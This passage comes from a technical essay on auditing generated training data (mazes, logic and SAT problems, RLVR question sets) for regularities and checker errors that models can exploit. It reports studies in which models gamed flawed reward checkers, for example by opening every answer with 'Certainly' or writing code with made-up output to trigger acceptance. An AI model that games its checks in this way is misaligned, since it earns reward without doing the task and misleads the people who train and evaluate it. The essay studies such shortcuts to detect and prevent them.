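An auditor needs to read the generator's code even when a paper describes it. Schwarzschild and colleagues, for instance, describe the start cells of their mazes as random, although every start is a dead end. One way to read the code is to list every choice the generator makes and check which never vary and which depend on the answer.

An auditor can easily spot generator choices that never vary. The program behind *TACIT* carves each DFS maze from the entrance, which is always the top-left cell, and always puts the exit at the bottom right. A model trained on these mazes never has to locate the entrance or exit. The entrance is also always a dead end because the search began there.

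A generator can also restrict where it places a maze on the grid. A 15-by-15 maze takes up 29 by 29 squares when its walls have squares of their own. It could fit in four positions on the 30-by-30 grid that Valmeekam and colleagues use, but their program uses only two, one square apart along one axis. The same outer line of the grid is therefore solid wall in every perfect maze, whereas grids with random walls usually have openings there. This difference might also help explain why models trained on Wilson's mazes solved almost none of the grids with random walls.

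Filters deserve as much attention as the generator. For the Searchformer mazes with random walls, *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) chose a random start and goal and kept the maze only if the shortest path had at least as many steps as the grid is wide. Nolte and colleagues later used these mazes with the same rule. On a large grid without walls, only about one in six random pairs of squares is that far apart. Walls lengthen the routes, so more pairs pass, but the start and goal still tend to be on opposite sides, and the position of one is therefore a clue to the position of the other.

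A generator's choices are most likely to reveal the answer when they depend on it. *Chain-of-Sketch* (Lotfi, Fini and colleagues, 2024) uses mazes in which a model has to decide whether two cells are connected. Its program makes a perfect maze with Kruskal's algorithm and takes the start cell from beside the first wall the algorithm picked. It chooses an end cell almost as far away as possible, then adds one wall to split the maze in two. The program places this wall across the route between start and end if the answer is to be "not connected", and somewhere else if not.

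On a two-by-two grid, half the cells in every maze are dead ends, but the rule for choosing the start picks a dead end only a third of the time. Kruskal's algorithm always opens the first wall it picks, which is one of the start's two walls. The start is then a dead end only if its other wall remains, and that wall is one of three equally likely to remain. This can't reveal the answer, because the program chooses the start the same way for both answers.

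The added wall is more of a concern. The program puts it in whichever permitted place makes the two parts most equal in size. In the four-by-four maze from the first section, the most even cut on the route from S to G leaves parts of nine and seven cells, while the most even cut elsewhere leaves thirteen and three, so the sizes alone would reveal the answer. Lotfi and colleagues designed their datasets to minimize such clues, and this one may be harmless, since a model that can measure the parts can perhaps also trace the route. But an auditor who has read the code knows to compare the sizes for the two answers.

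*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason* (2026) describes a logic problem generator with good safeguards. To make a statement unprovable, it corrupts one axiom picked at random from the whole proof. It also invents new names for every problem and shuffles the axioms and the answer options, so neither vocabulary nor position is a clue.

### Wrong answers and impossible tasks

Reading the code also turns up plain errors. In 2026, *Reasoning Core* audited its own generators and two other collections, REASONING GYM and SynLogic. Language models reviewed the source code, example problems, stored answers and checkers. Separately, a small model attempted easy problems, and whenever it got less than full marks, a stronger model and then a person investigated. The audit confirmed serious defects in 13 of REASONING GYM's 105 tasks and in nine of SynLogic's generators. *Reasoning Core* had already fixed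 faults in its own collection, so these counts can't be used to rank the three.

One SynLogic puzzle asks the solver to place stars on a grid so that no two touch, even diagonally. For the default four-by-four grid, the code always stores this solution:

```
* . . .
. . . *
. * . .
. . * .
```

The two lowest stars touch. The program has a function that would catch this, but it doesn't run by default. The fixed layout is also an extreme signature, because a model could learn to reproduce the stored answer without reading the puzzle.

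In SynLogic's version of futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells, the generator fills in the numbers and then picks each sign at random, regardless of the numbers. With the default four signs, only $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%, of the stored answers are expected to obey all the signs.

A trial run can't find every error. One REASONING GYM checker converts both the model's answer and the stored answer to true-or-false values before comparing them. Python treats any non-empty text as true, including the word "False", so every answer gets full marks. The small model's attempts at this task would never reveal this error, so someone has to read the checker to find it. Trial runs also miss shortcuts, because they flag problems that a model gets wrong and a shortcut helps it answer correctly.

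Some environments contain tasks that nobody could complete. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 500 websites that a language model had written for training web agents. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, meaning that the auditors' program found a sequence of actions that completed them. Simple checks for broken links and invalid database entries raised this to only 53.2%, because they did not detect faults such as a missing step in a workflow. Repeated checking and repair, partly by language models, raised it to 94.8%.

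Infeasible tasks make an agent's failures hard to interpret. They may also create a signature, because an agent can complete only the feasible tasks, and whatever those tasks have in common becomes a regularity in the rewarded data.

### Measuring the output

Some regularities follow from the code in ways that a reader is unlikely to foresee. Game researchers look for them by plotting a large sample of levels on a few chosen statistics, a method called expressive range analysis. Smith and Whitehead, in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, introduced it in 2010 using Launchpad, their generator of platform-game levels. The method has four steps:

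1. Choose statistics that describe a whole level and that the generator does not set directly.
2. Generate many levels and calculate the statistics for each.
3. Plot the levels on a grid, with colour showing how many have each combination of values.
4. Change the generator's settings and compare the plots.

Smith and Whitehead generated 10,000 levels and plotted how closely each level's platforms followed a straight line against how forgiving the level was. The levels were straighter than they expected. They attribute this to a rule, added late in development, that made the generator slightly more likely to repeat a component it had just used. Upward jumps then tended to follow one another and form straight slopes. The researchers write that they would never have noticed this effect without the plot.

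The choice of statistics largely determines what such a plot can show. Withington and Tokarchuk (2023), in *The Right Variety*, note that levels can vary widely on the two plotted statistics and hardly at all on a third. They compared more than 150 pairs of statistics on about 9,000 Super Mario levels, and one of their criteria for a good pair is that the two statistics are not strongly correlated. By that standard, dead ends and junctions are a poor pair for perfect mazes, because the number of one nearly determines the number of the other. Dead ends and solution length are a better pair, because Wilson's algorithm and simplified Prim's produce similar shares of dead ends, but Wilson's solutions are about twice as long.

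Corner plots, from Adam Summerville's *Expanding Expressive Range*, show many pairs of statistics at once. But *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) notes that two-dimensional plots make it hard to study how several statistics interact.

Game designers use these plots to look for variety, but an auditor looking for shortcuts needs to know which statistics predict the answer. The auditor can find out by making a separate plot for each possible answer. For the connected and unconnected mazes of Lotfi and colleagues, a difference between the two plots of part sizes would confirm the suspicion raised by the code.

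### Training a classifier

A classifier can pick up differences that nobody thought to measure. The auditor trains a small network on equal numbers of mazes from the audited generator and a comparison generator, then tests whether the network can tell new ones apart. No published study appears to have done this for the standard maze algorithms. The closest work is *Visualising Generative Spaces Using Convolutional Neural Network Embeddings* (2022), which maps generated levels by a network's internal values instead of hand-picked statistics.

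The formula from the first section gives the best accuracy any classifier could reach. On the 2-by-3 grid, that limit is 59.4% for telling DFS (with a random start) from Wilson's, and 52.1% for telling Kruskal's from Wilson's. A real test needs enough mazes to distinguish an accuracy that close to 50% from guessing, because a classifier that only guesses has about a 3% chance of scoring above 53% on 1,000 new mazes.

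High accuracy can also come from something trivial, such as thicker lines in one set of pictures. The auditor should draw all the mazes with the same code and check that the classifier can't distinguish two batches from the same generator. Showing the classifier only the walls, or only the start and goal, then helps locate the difference. If accuracy stays near 50%, the generators may still differ in a way this network can't learn.

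### Hiding what the task depends on

To test whether a difference between generators helps a model solve the task, an auditor can train a model on only a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to solve it, as Hu and colleagues did with RAVEN's answer options. For a maze, the auditor could hide the walls and ask for the first move. For text problems, the checklist in *Reasoning Core* recommends trying to predict the answer from the problem's length, words or formatting.

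The result needs a comparison set, because positions alone help somewhat in any maze. For example, if the goal is just to the right of the start, moving right is a good guess. The model's score is suspicious only if it exceeds a similar model's score on mazes from a generator without the suspected regularity.

Lotfi and colleagues hid random patches of their pictures during both training and testing. On a well-known collection of photographs, a network did well even with 90% of each picture hidden. In another task, the network had to tell whether a set of linked dots formed one loop or two, and it could not learn to do this once 30% was hidden. This suggests that small parts of the loop pictures contain no easy clue. They did not run the test on their mazes.

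A low score does not rule out a shortcut. Suppose that the start and end markers in a maze are each red or blue, and the colours match only when the two cells are connected. A model that sees only one marker cannot use its colour to predict the answer, but a model that sees both can. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this problem in artificial and real datasets. The auditor should therefore hide what the task depends on and as little else as possible.

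### A worked audit

The following environment is imaginary, and small enough to allow exact results. A mouse searches for cheese on the 2-by-3 grid.

```
A --- B --- C
|     |     |
D --- E --- F
```

The program carves a maze by depth-first search, starting from a random cell, and puts the mouse in that cell. It puts the cheese in the cell with the longest walking distance from the mouse, and discards the maze if the mouse could reach the cheese in fewer than four moves. For comparison, the auditor makes mazes with Wilson's algorithm and puts the mouse and the cheese in two random cells.

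The code starts the mouse where the search began, so the mouse is always in a dead end. It puts the cheese in the farthest cell, which is always a dead end in a perfect maze. In the comparison set, a random cell is a dead end 42.2% of the time. The filter ensures that every solution has at least four moves, compared with 13.3% of solutions in the comparison set.

The auditor plots dead ends against solution length. The comparison mazes can have twelve combinations of these values, but the audited mazes have only two. Of the audited mazes, 81.3% have two dead ends and a five-move solution that passes through every cell, and the rest have three dead ends and a four-move solution. The auditor also finds the cheese in a cell next to the mouse, on the other side of a wall, in 62.5% of the audited mazes and 13.3% of the comparison mazes.

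The best possible classifier identifies the generator 64.0% of the time from the walls alone, and 97.8% of the time when the positions of the mouse and the cheese are included. The second figure is so high because the program produces only 20 of the 450 possible combinations of maze, mouse and cheese.

**Hidden input.** The auditor hides the walls and asks for the mouse's first move. If the mouse is at A, the cheese must be at B, C, D or F, and each of these positions occurs with only one maze. The correct first move is down for cheese at B or F, and right for cheese at C or D. If the mouse is at B, the cheese must be at A or C, and the correct first move is directly away from it. The other starting cells are mirror images of these two. A model can therefore get the first move right every time from the positions of the mouse and cheese alone.

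In the comparison set, the best guess from the positions of the mouse and cheese is right 63.6% of the time. This figure follows from the electrical rule for uniform mazes: the chance that the route leaves by a given passage equals the current through that passage when one ampere flows from mouse to cheese. A random choice among moves that stay on the grid would be right only 44.4% of the time, so a score above random guessing is not enough to show a flaw.

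The filter makes the shortcut worse. Without it, the model's best score would be 88.9%, because a mouse in a middle cell would sometimes have to start through the passage between B and E. Those mazes have three-move solutions, and the filter discards them all.

| Regularity | Check | Audited mazes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse starts in a dead end | Code | 100% | 42.2% |
| Cheese is in a dead end | Code | 100% | 42.2% |
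| Solution has at least four moves | Code | 100% | 13.3% |
| Solution passes through every cell | Measurement | 81.3% | 3.6% |
| Cheese is next to the mouse, behind a wall | Measurement | 62.5% | 13.3% |
| Walls identify the generator | Classifier | 64.0% | 50% (guessing) |
| Walls, mouse and cheese identify the generator | Classifier | 97.8% | 50% (guessing) |
| Positions alone give the first move | Hidden input | 100% | 63.6% |

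On a larger grid, two positions could not determine the first move so completely, but a weaker link might remain. Such a link comes from the carving, the placement and the filter together and isn't written anywhere in the code, so the auditor could easily miss it by considering each step separately.

### What the checks miss

The worked audit missed that the generator's mazes have no loops, a regularity DT-Net came to rely on. Both sets consisted of perfect mazes, which never contain loops, so comparing them could not reveal it. An auditor should use several comparison sets, including some that break rules the generator always follows.

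Some regularities also don't exist until an agent acts. For example, an auditor who examined the T-shaped maze without an agent would not find the link between location and goal.

These checks also can't show whether a model will use the regularities they find. As *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out, a model trained on part of the input differs from one trained on all of it, so its score describes only the dataset. Hiding part of the input from the full model doesn't show what it normally uses either, because it has never trained on such inputs and may behave oddly on them.

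A model trained on the full input may well ignore an available clue. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It took examples that a model could answer from the second sentence alone and edited the rest of the input so that the right answer changed. Models trained on the full input could use the edited text to override the clue. Similarly, an agent trained in the imaginary environment might learn to look at the walls, even though it could always choose its first move without them.

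## How can an auditor tell whether a trained model uses what was found?

An auditor has to change only the regularity and see whether the model's performance changes. With too little training or too few test items, the auditor can miss a shortcut that the model relies on. This is the main weakness of Xin's audit of GooseReason, in which a faint regularity seemed to go unused.

### Two models, two tests

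If altered test instances are harder, a model's score on them will fall even if it never used the regularity. A second model, trained on data without the regularity, shows how much harder they are. Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy of a model trained on data $i$ and tested on data $j$, where data 1 has the regularity and data 2 lacks it. The quantity of interest is

$$(A_{11}-A_{12})-(A_{21}-A_{22}).$$

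Suppose the first model falls from 90% to 70% on the altered instances. If the second model also drops 20 points, the altered instances are just harder. If it drops only 2 points, the other 18 points of the first model's drop must come from the difference in training data.

Both models need the same number of examples and the same amount of training, and the two sets of examples should be equally difficult. Otherwise the comparison may measure the effect of quantity or difficulty instead.

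### The GooseReason audit

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) introduces GooseReason-0.7M, a dataset of over 700,000 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, programming and science. To make each question, GPT-5 removed a few important steps from a worked solution and wrote plausible but wrong replacements. A model in training has to pick out the original steps.

Xin asked whether a model could do this by recognising which option GPT-5 didn't write. To see whether the options differ at all, Xin measured five statistics that ignore meaning: the share of rare words, variation in word length, variation in sentence length, the unpredictability of the characters, and the mix of parts of speech. Xin then tested whether two kinds of classifier could tell right options from wrong ones using only these numbers.

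The table gives each classifier's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right option above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Subject | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.562 | 0.551 |
| Mathematics | 0.584 | 0.598 |
| Science | 0.583 | 0.569 |
| Code | 0.416 | 0.503 |

An AUROC of 0.562 is a weak signal. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, choosing the highest-scoring of four options would be right about 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But a language model reads the whole text and might find stronger clues than these five statistics provide.

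To test whether a trained model uses the difference in style between right and wrong options, Xin had a small language model paraphrase every option, which should remove that difference. In code, the paraphraser changed only variable names, formatting and comments, because a full rewrite might have repaired the errors in the wrong options. Xin then used RLVR to train two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, one on 3,000 original questions and the other on 3,000 questions with paraphrased options.

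Both copies answered 900 new four-option questions in three versions. The original version was unchanged, and the neutralised version had every option paraphrased. The adversarial version was the same as the neutralised one, except that one wrong option kept its original wording as bait. Xin defines the exploitation gap as

$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy(neutralised)}-\text{accuracy(adversarial)}.$$

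A model that had learned to prefer unparaphrased text should fall for the bait and have a large gap.

| Trained on | Original | Neutralised | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

The model trained on original questions did not have the larger gap. Xin concludes that the model did not exploit a detectable artefact, at least with this amount of training.

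### Why the result is weak

The test was too small to detect an effect of the likely size. With 900 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 0.03, if the four scores are independent. The observed difference of −0.006 is therefore compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −0.06 to +0.05. A model that made full use of the signal the classifiers found, but otherwise guessed, would choose the bait 31% of the time and each other option 23% of the time. Its accuracy would fall from 25% to 23%, a gap of 0.02. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 18,000 questions, which the dataset could easily supply.

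The models also had little chance to learn. Training lasted 60 steps with a batch size of eight, so each model saw at most 480 of its 3,000 questions. It gave two answers to each, and the training algorithm uses only differences between answers to the same question. At an accuracy of about 0.28, two answers are both right or both wrong about 60% of the time, which leaves fewer than 200 questions the model could learn from. On the original questions, the two models scored only 3 and 5 points above guessing. Xin gives no score for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether training had any effect.

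Both models did worse than guessing on the neutralised questions, and in mathematics they scored 10% and 12%. One possible reason is that they often failed to give a valid letter. Xin allowed just 16 tokens per answer and turned off the model's reasoning mode.

A more basic flaw is that GPT-5 wrote the bait. A model that had learned to avoid GPT-5's style would avoid the bait too, and its gap could be negative. Better bait would be a passage from the original source that doesn't fit the missing steps.

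Contrary to Xin's assumption, language models wrote or edited some of the right answers. The code solutions came from another language model, according to Lu and colleagues. The science solutions came from textbooks, but Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to refine them. In these subjects, a model would have to distinguish GPT-5's style from another language model's.

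A positive control, a test on an effect known to be present, would have revealed some of these problems. For example, Xin could have trained a third copy on questions whose right answers were all in capital letters. If 60 steps were too few to learn even that, the main result would not be evidence about subtler clues.

### A classifier that does worse than guessing

In all ten code questions Xin inspected, the wrong options were copies of the right one with a single change, such as < instead of >. Xin attributes the AUROC of 0.416 to this similarity, but if right and wrong options look the same, a classifier should score about 0.5. Chance can't explain the shortfall, because the sampling error is only about 0.006 even if just one option in ten is right.

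Xin's split of the options between training and testing may be responsible. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, show that a classifier can do systematically worse than guessing when a split separates matched items. In their example, a brain scan reads 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second, whichever task the person is doing. Task A comes first in two runs and task B in the other two. Suppose the classifier trains on three runs and is tested on one where A came first. In two of its three training runs A came second, so it learns to link A with 20. It then gets both test trials wrong, and the same happens whichever run is left out.

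Code options could produce the same effect. If the right option is in the test set, all its near-copies in the training set are labelled "wrong", so a classifier that has memorised them gives the right option a low score. If a wrong option is in the test set, the right one is in the training set three-quarters of the time and raises the wrong option's score. A classifier that memorised every question perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.125, so one that memorised a little could well have an AUROC of 0.416. Boosted trees can memorise small clusters of examples but logistic regression can't, which fits its AUROC of 0.503.

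This explanation is unproven. If Xin trained one classifier on all three subjects, patterns from mathematics and science might instead have led it to favour wrong answers in code. An auditor could check by labelling a random option in each code question as "right" and repeating the analysis. If the AUROC fell below 0.5 again, the split would be the cause, and keeping all the options for a question on the same side of the split would fix it. The same precaution applies to a maze classifier if the mazes come in matched pairs.

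### A more informative null result

Finding no effect is more informative when the experiment could have found one. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied programming tasks that come with only about three tests each, so some wrong programs pass. One group of models trained with rewards from these tests, and another with rewards from about 100 extra tests per task. Both groups trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with the same five random seeds.

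Before training, Zhang decided that a loss of up to 1.5 percentage points on new tasks would count as negligible. The models with the weaker tests ended up 0.20 points behind, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. Both groups had improved by more than 2 points on new tasks from the same collection, so a failure to learn can't explain the small difference.

Zhang also tested the models before training. Among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, nine of the 11 most persistent mistakes were at least as common before training as after it. The weak original tests rewarded errors the models already made, and training did not seem to teach new ones. Without this comparison, an auditor might have mistaken the rewarded errors for learned exploitation.

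Checking the tasks before training predicted where the two sets of tests would disagree. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 45.9% of rewarded answers on tasks the check flagged and 2.1% on the rest. Zhang confirmed just under half of these programs as wrong. Many of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits. Rewarding the wrong programs did little harm to the models' ability on new tasks. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training might give a different result.

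### Ruling out the wrong answers

Other experiments suggest that models learn shortcuts from multiple-choice questions. A model can often find the right answer by rejecting options that are obviously wrong. Lu and colleagues saw this when they gave a model only three options per question, and they chose nine for GooseReason partly to make this kind of elimination harder.

In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) varied only the wrong answers in exam questions. They reduced each question from ten options to the right answer and one wrong answer. The wrong answer was either random, the one the model was least likely to choose, or the one it was most likely to choose. They then trained models on these questions with RLVR and tested them with all ten options.

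| Wrong answer in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest | 53.22% | 46.98% |

With the weakest wrong answers, the models soon got many training questions right on every attempt, and their responses became shorter. One would expect both changes if the models were rejecting the bad option without working out the answer.

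A simpler possible explanation for the lower test scores is that questions with weak wrong answers are easier, and a model learns nothing more from a question once it always gets it right. The intervention changed both the difficulty of the questions and the opportunity to eliminate wrong answers, so we can't separate their effects using the scores.

Guo and colleagues therefore also counted responses that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, using a language model's judgements that people then checked. These made up 24.1% of responses when questions had two options and 9.5% when they had ten. In a separate comparison, replacing weak wrong options with stronger ones cut the share from 26.0% to 11.0%. The models were thus often rewarded without solving the problem, though some of those rewards came from lucky guesses rather than elimination.

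A model can also come to depend on the number of options. Scores were generally best when training and test questions had the same number of options, so a fair test of elimination should keep that number fixed too.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model may also fail to exploit an error in the checker if the error follows no pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if it is equally likely for all answers that are equally correct. A systematic error depends on some property of the question or answer, such as a keyword. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one.

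Suppose a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, both at random. A right answer then earns more than a wrong one by an average of

$$J=(1-\rho^-)-\rho^+.$$

As long as $J$ is positive, training still favours right answers, but the signal is weaker. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.8.

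Egashira and colleagues planted random and systematic errors in the checker for an arithmetic task from REASONING GYM. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final score. Systematic rejections also mostly delayed learning. For example, when the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model began its responses with that word and stopped improving early. When the keyword was "python", the model wrote code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

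To explain the difference, the researchers measured how well answers containing a trigger did under a perfect checker, relative to other answers to the same question. If $S_t$ is the set of answers containing trigger $t$ and $A^*(y)$ is the relative score of answer $y$, the measure is

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

Its sign and the trigger's frequency before training together gave a good indication of the outcome.

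| Trigger before training | Found in better answers ($C>0$) | Found in worse answers ($C<0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Learning stops early | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Learning can still stop early | Trigger fades, with little effect |

Xin is right that a flaw can be detectable and still go unused, since a model may rarely come across it or may have reasons to avoid it. This also means an auditor can't predict use from the size of a flaw. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Accepting them on only one side halved the range of accepted errors but led to worse results.

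The amount of training also matters. Models had almost fully exploited the near-miss flaw by about step 50, after writing 12,800 answers, whereas Xin's models wrote at most 960 each. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that training records are in general not enough for a developer to detect wrongly accepted answers.

### Changing one thing in a maze

A good maze experiment would change the pattern of dead ends but not the length of the solution, because solution length can affect scores by itself. One way is to keep the solution path and redraw only the side branches. Here is the four-by-four maze from the first section, followed by a version with two walls moved.

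```
+---+---+---+---+      +---+---+---+---+
| S   o         |      | S   o         |
+---+   +---+   +      +---+   +---+   +
|     o   o |   |      |     o   o |   |
+   +---+   +---+      +---+---+   +---+
|   |     o   o |      |         o   o |
+   +   +---+   +      +---+   +---+   +
|   |       | G |      |           | G |
+---+---+---+---+      +---+---+---+---+
```

Both mazes have the same solution path, with side branches leaving it at the same three cells. Each has nine cells off the path, and dead-end filling takes three rounds on either. But the left maze has five dead ends and the right maze has seven. The right maze also has two more junctions, as the identity $D=2+J_3+2J_4$ requires, so the experiment treats dead ends and junctions as one factor.

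A program could make many such pairs on larger grids by redrawing the branches under two rules, one favouring long corridors and the other short ones. The experimenter would train one group of solvers on each kind of maze and test both groups on both kinds, which gives the four scores for the formula at the start of this section. For models that write out a search, the pairs should also match in trace length.

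Each group needs many solvers with different seeds. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated one training run from different starting parameters, the score changed from 56.2% to 64.9%, which suggests a standard deviation of around 6 points between runs. The difference between the groups' average scores on one test would have a standard error of nearly 4 points with five solvers per group, and about 2 points with 20. The experimenter should decide in advance how small a difference would count as negligible, as Zhang did.

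A positive control would also be useful. Another group of solvers could train on mazes with a faint dot at every correct turn and then take a test without the dots. If their scores didn't fall, the experiment would probably miss reliance on dead ends as well.

An auditor who changes one factor at a time can miss a regularity that the model uses if another can take its place. Suppose a solver can recognise wrong branches either by their short corridors or by their position relative to the goal. Removing either clue alone might have no effect, because the solver could fall back on the other. The auditor should therefore change each factor separately and then both together.

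#### Agents that move

An agent needs separate scores for competence and destination, as the section on goals explained.

The experimenter can measure competence in new mazes where the cheese and the suspected feature are together. The score is the shortest distance to the cheese divided by the number of steps the agent takes, or zero if it never arrives. To test destination, the experimenter separates the cheese from the feature, as in the dead-end test proposed in that section, and records which the agent reaches first.

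| When together | When separated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Goes directly to the cheese | No sign that the agent uses the feature |
| Direct | Gets lost more often, without favouring the feature | The agent uses the feature to find its way |
| Direct | Goes directly to the feature | The agent pursues the feature |
| Often lost | Any result | The agent is not competent enough for a conclusion |

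Agents trained with the cheese and the feature in unrelated places are again the baseline. If they also get lost more often when the two are apart, mazes with that layout are probably just harder. If the results suggest that the audited agent uses or pursues the feature, overwriting values inside its network, as Mini and colleagues did with their maze agent, can help locate the part responsible.

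## Which changes to the training data remove the problem?

Several changes to the training data can stop a model from relying on a particular regularity, but none removes every regularity. They all require the developer to produce instances in which following the regularity gives the wrong result. Earlier sections covered some simple changes, such as adding loops to mazes, moving the coin in some CoinRun levels and balancing the difficulty of graphs. The table compares five others.

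| Change | What the developer needs | Best result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix several generators | Generators that differ in the regularity | At least 95.6% on problems from the mixture | 55.2% on the hardest problems from a slightly altered generator |
| Build matched pairs | A tiny edit that changes the answer | Solved 85% of satisfiable problems of new kinds | The edit itself can be a clue |
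| Choose levels by regret | Some separating levels, with correct rewards | Worked with one separating level in 100,000 | Worse than ordinary training in one game |
| Learn from unlabelled levels | New levels with the coin moved | Coin reached in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1% | Tested in one game, with a secret algorithm |
| Ask a language model for feedback | Recorded runs with the cheese moved | Better in seven of ten set-ups | No gain when the cheese was always in the corner |

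### Mixing generators

Training on several generators instead of one does not necessarily remove the problem. In the experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on a mixture of their two samplers of logic problems. It did well on that mixture but not on slightly altered problems, where its accuracy fell from 98.1% on those needing no reasoning steps to 92.5% on those needing two and 65.8% on those needing four. So BERT had learned to handle both samplers without learning a method that works on a third. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that adding more samplers would eventually solve this, though they tried only two.

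Removing one clue from a single sampler's output doesn't help much either. *Reasoning in Transformers*, a 2024 replication, trained BERT on rules-first problems and reported 86.7% overall accuracy on truth-first ones. Balancing the number of rules raised this only to 87.5%.

A model can do well on data from a mixture of generators by working out which generator made each instance and using the shortcut that works for that generator. This would be easy with mazes, because a 15-by-15 maze has about 22 dead ends if DFS made it and about 66 if Wilson's algorithm did, with standard deviations of only about 5 and 7. Hardly any maze in an equal mixture of the two would have 45 dead ends, so mixing the generators adds a regularity of its own to the data.

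A generator with an adjustable setting could fill the gap. Growing Tree can extend the maze from the newest cell, as DFS does, or from a random cell, which makes many more dead ends. If a program chose the newest cell with probability $q$ at each step and a random cell otherwise, and drew a new $q$ for every maze, the number of dead ends would probably vary across the whole range.

Matching one statistic leaves others unmatched. On the 2-by-3 grid, a mixture of 21.6% DFS mazes and 78.4% Kruskal's mazes leaves the middle passage open exactly 60% of the time, as Wilson's algorithm does. But the mixture averages 2.508 dead ends, compared with 2.533 for Wilson's algorithm, and it produces the H-shaped maze 5.6% of the time instead of 6.7%.

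Valmeekam and colleagues trained each maze model on a single generator, so they did not test mixing generators, but their results suggest that a mixture should include mazes with loops. Reinforcement learning on grids with random walls, which can contain loops, raised one model's score on Wilson's mazes from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the same training on Wilson's mazes hardly helped on mazes with loops. But the model trained on random walls still solved only 27.9% of DFS mazes, so including loops is not enough on its own.

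A fair test of a mixture of generators keeps one out of training and uses it only for testing. Repeating this for each generator would show whether the model has learned something general or only the generators it was trained on.

### Why not just use Wilson's algorithm?

Wilson's algorithm doesn't produce neutral training data, because an even choice among all perfect mazes nearly always gives the same texture.

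Zhang and colleagues rejected uniform sampling for the same reason. More than 99.99% of the logic problems in their space have 30 predicates (properties such as "kind") and 120 rules, the largest numbers allowed, because there are far more ways to write a long problem than a short one. They instead chose the numbers of predicates, facts and rules first, with each size equally likely, and then filled in the problem.

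A maze developer could first choose how much branching a maze should have, then choose a maze with that amount. This would give the model more variety, but the developer has to decide which features to vary. Uniform sampling also fixes the mix of features, so it doesn't avoid that decision.

### Matched pairs

Another approach is to make training instances in pairs that are almost identical but have different answers. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* for satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition, called a clause, is a list of literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true.

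Many SAT generators give away the answer. For example, a problem with more clauses is less likely to have a solution. Selsam and colleagues built each pair in three steps:

1. Add random clauses one at a time, using an ordinary SAT solver to check whether a solution still exists.
2. Stop at the first clause that leaves no solution. This is the unsatisfiable problem.
3. Negate one literal in that last clause. This is the satisfiable problem.

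The third step, negating one literal in the last clause, always makes the problem solvable again. Adding that clause left the problem with no solution, so every solution to the earlier clauses must make all of its literals false. Negating any one of them makes it true, so those solutions now solve the whole problem.

| Problem | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | A or B | not A or B | not B or C | not B or not C |
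| Satisfiable | A or B | not A or B | not B or C | B or not C |

The first two clauses force B to be true, and the third then forces C to be true. That contradicts the last clause of the unsatisfiable problem but not the last clause of the satisfiable one.

Both problems have the same number of clauses, the same clause lengths and the same variables in each clause, so none of these can predict the answer. More generally, let $q$ be the share of pairs in which a classifier gives the two problems different answers. In every other pair it gets exactly one problem right, so its accuracy is at most

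$$\frac{1-q}{2}+q=\frac{1+q}{2}.$$

Selsam and colleagues' network, NeuroSAT, scored 85% on new problems with 40 variables. The problems came in pairs that differed in only one literal out of about a thousand, so NeuroSAT must have told the two apart in at least 70% of pairs.

One faint clue remains in how often each variable appears with and without "not". The earlier clauses force every literal in the last clause to be false, so they probably contain the opposite literals more often. Negating a literal in the last clause therefore tends to increase the imbalance between that variable's two counts. In the example, B appears equally often with and without "not" in the unsatisfiable problem, but three times out of four without it in the satisfiable one. This clue is almost useless in NeuroSAT's problems, because one change of sign shifts the total imbalance by at most 2, while the standard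 deviation of that total across problems is roughly 19. A classifier using only this total would be right about 52% of the time.

#### Did the pairs lead to a better method?

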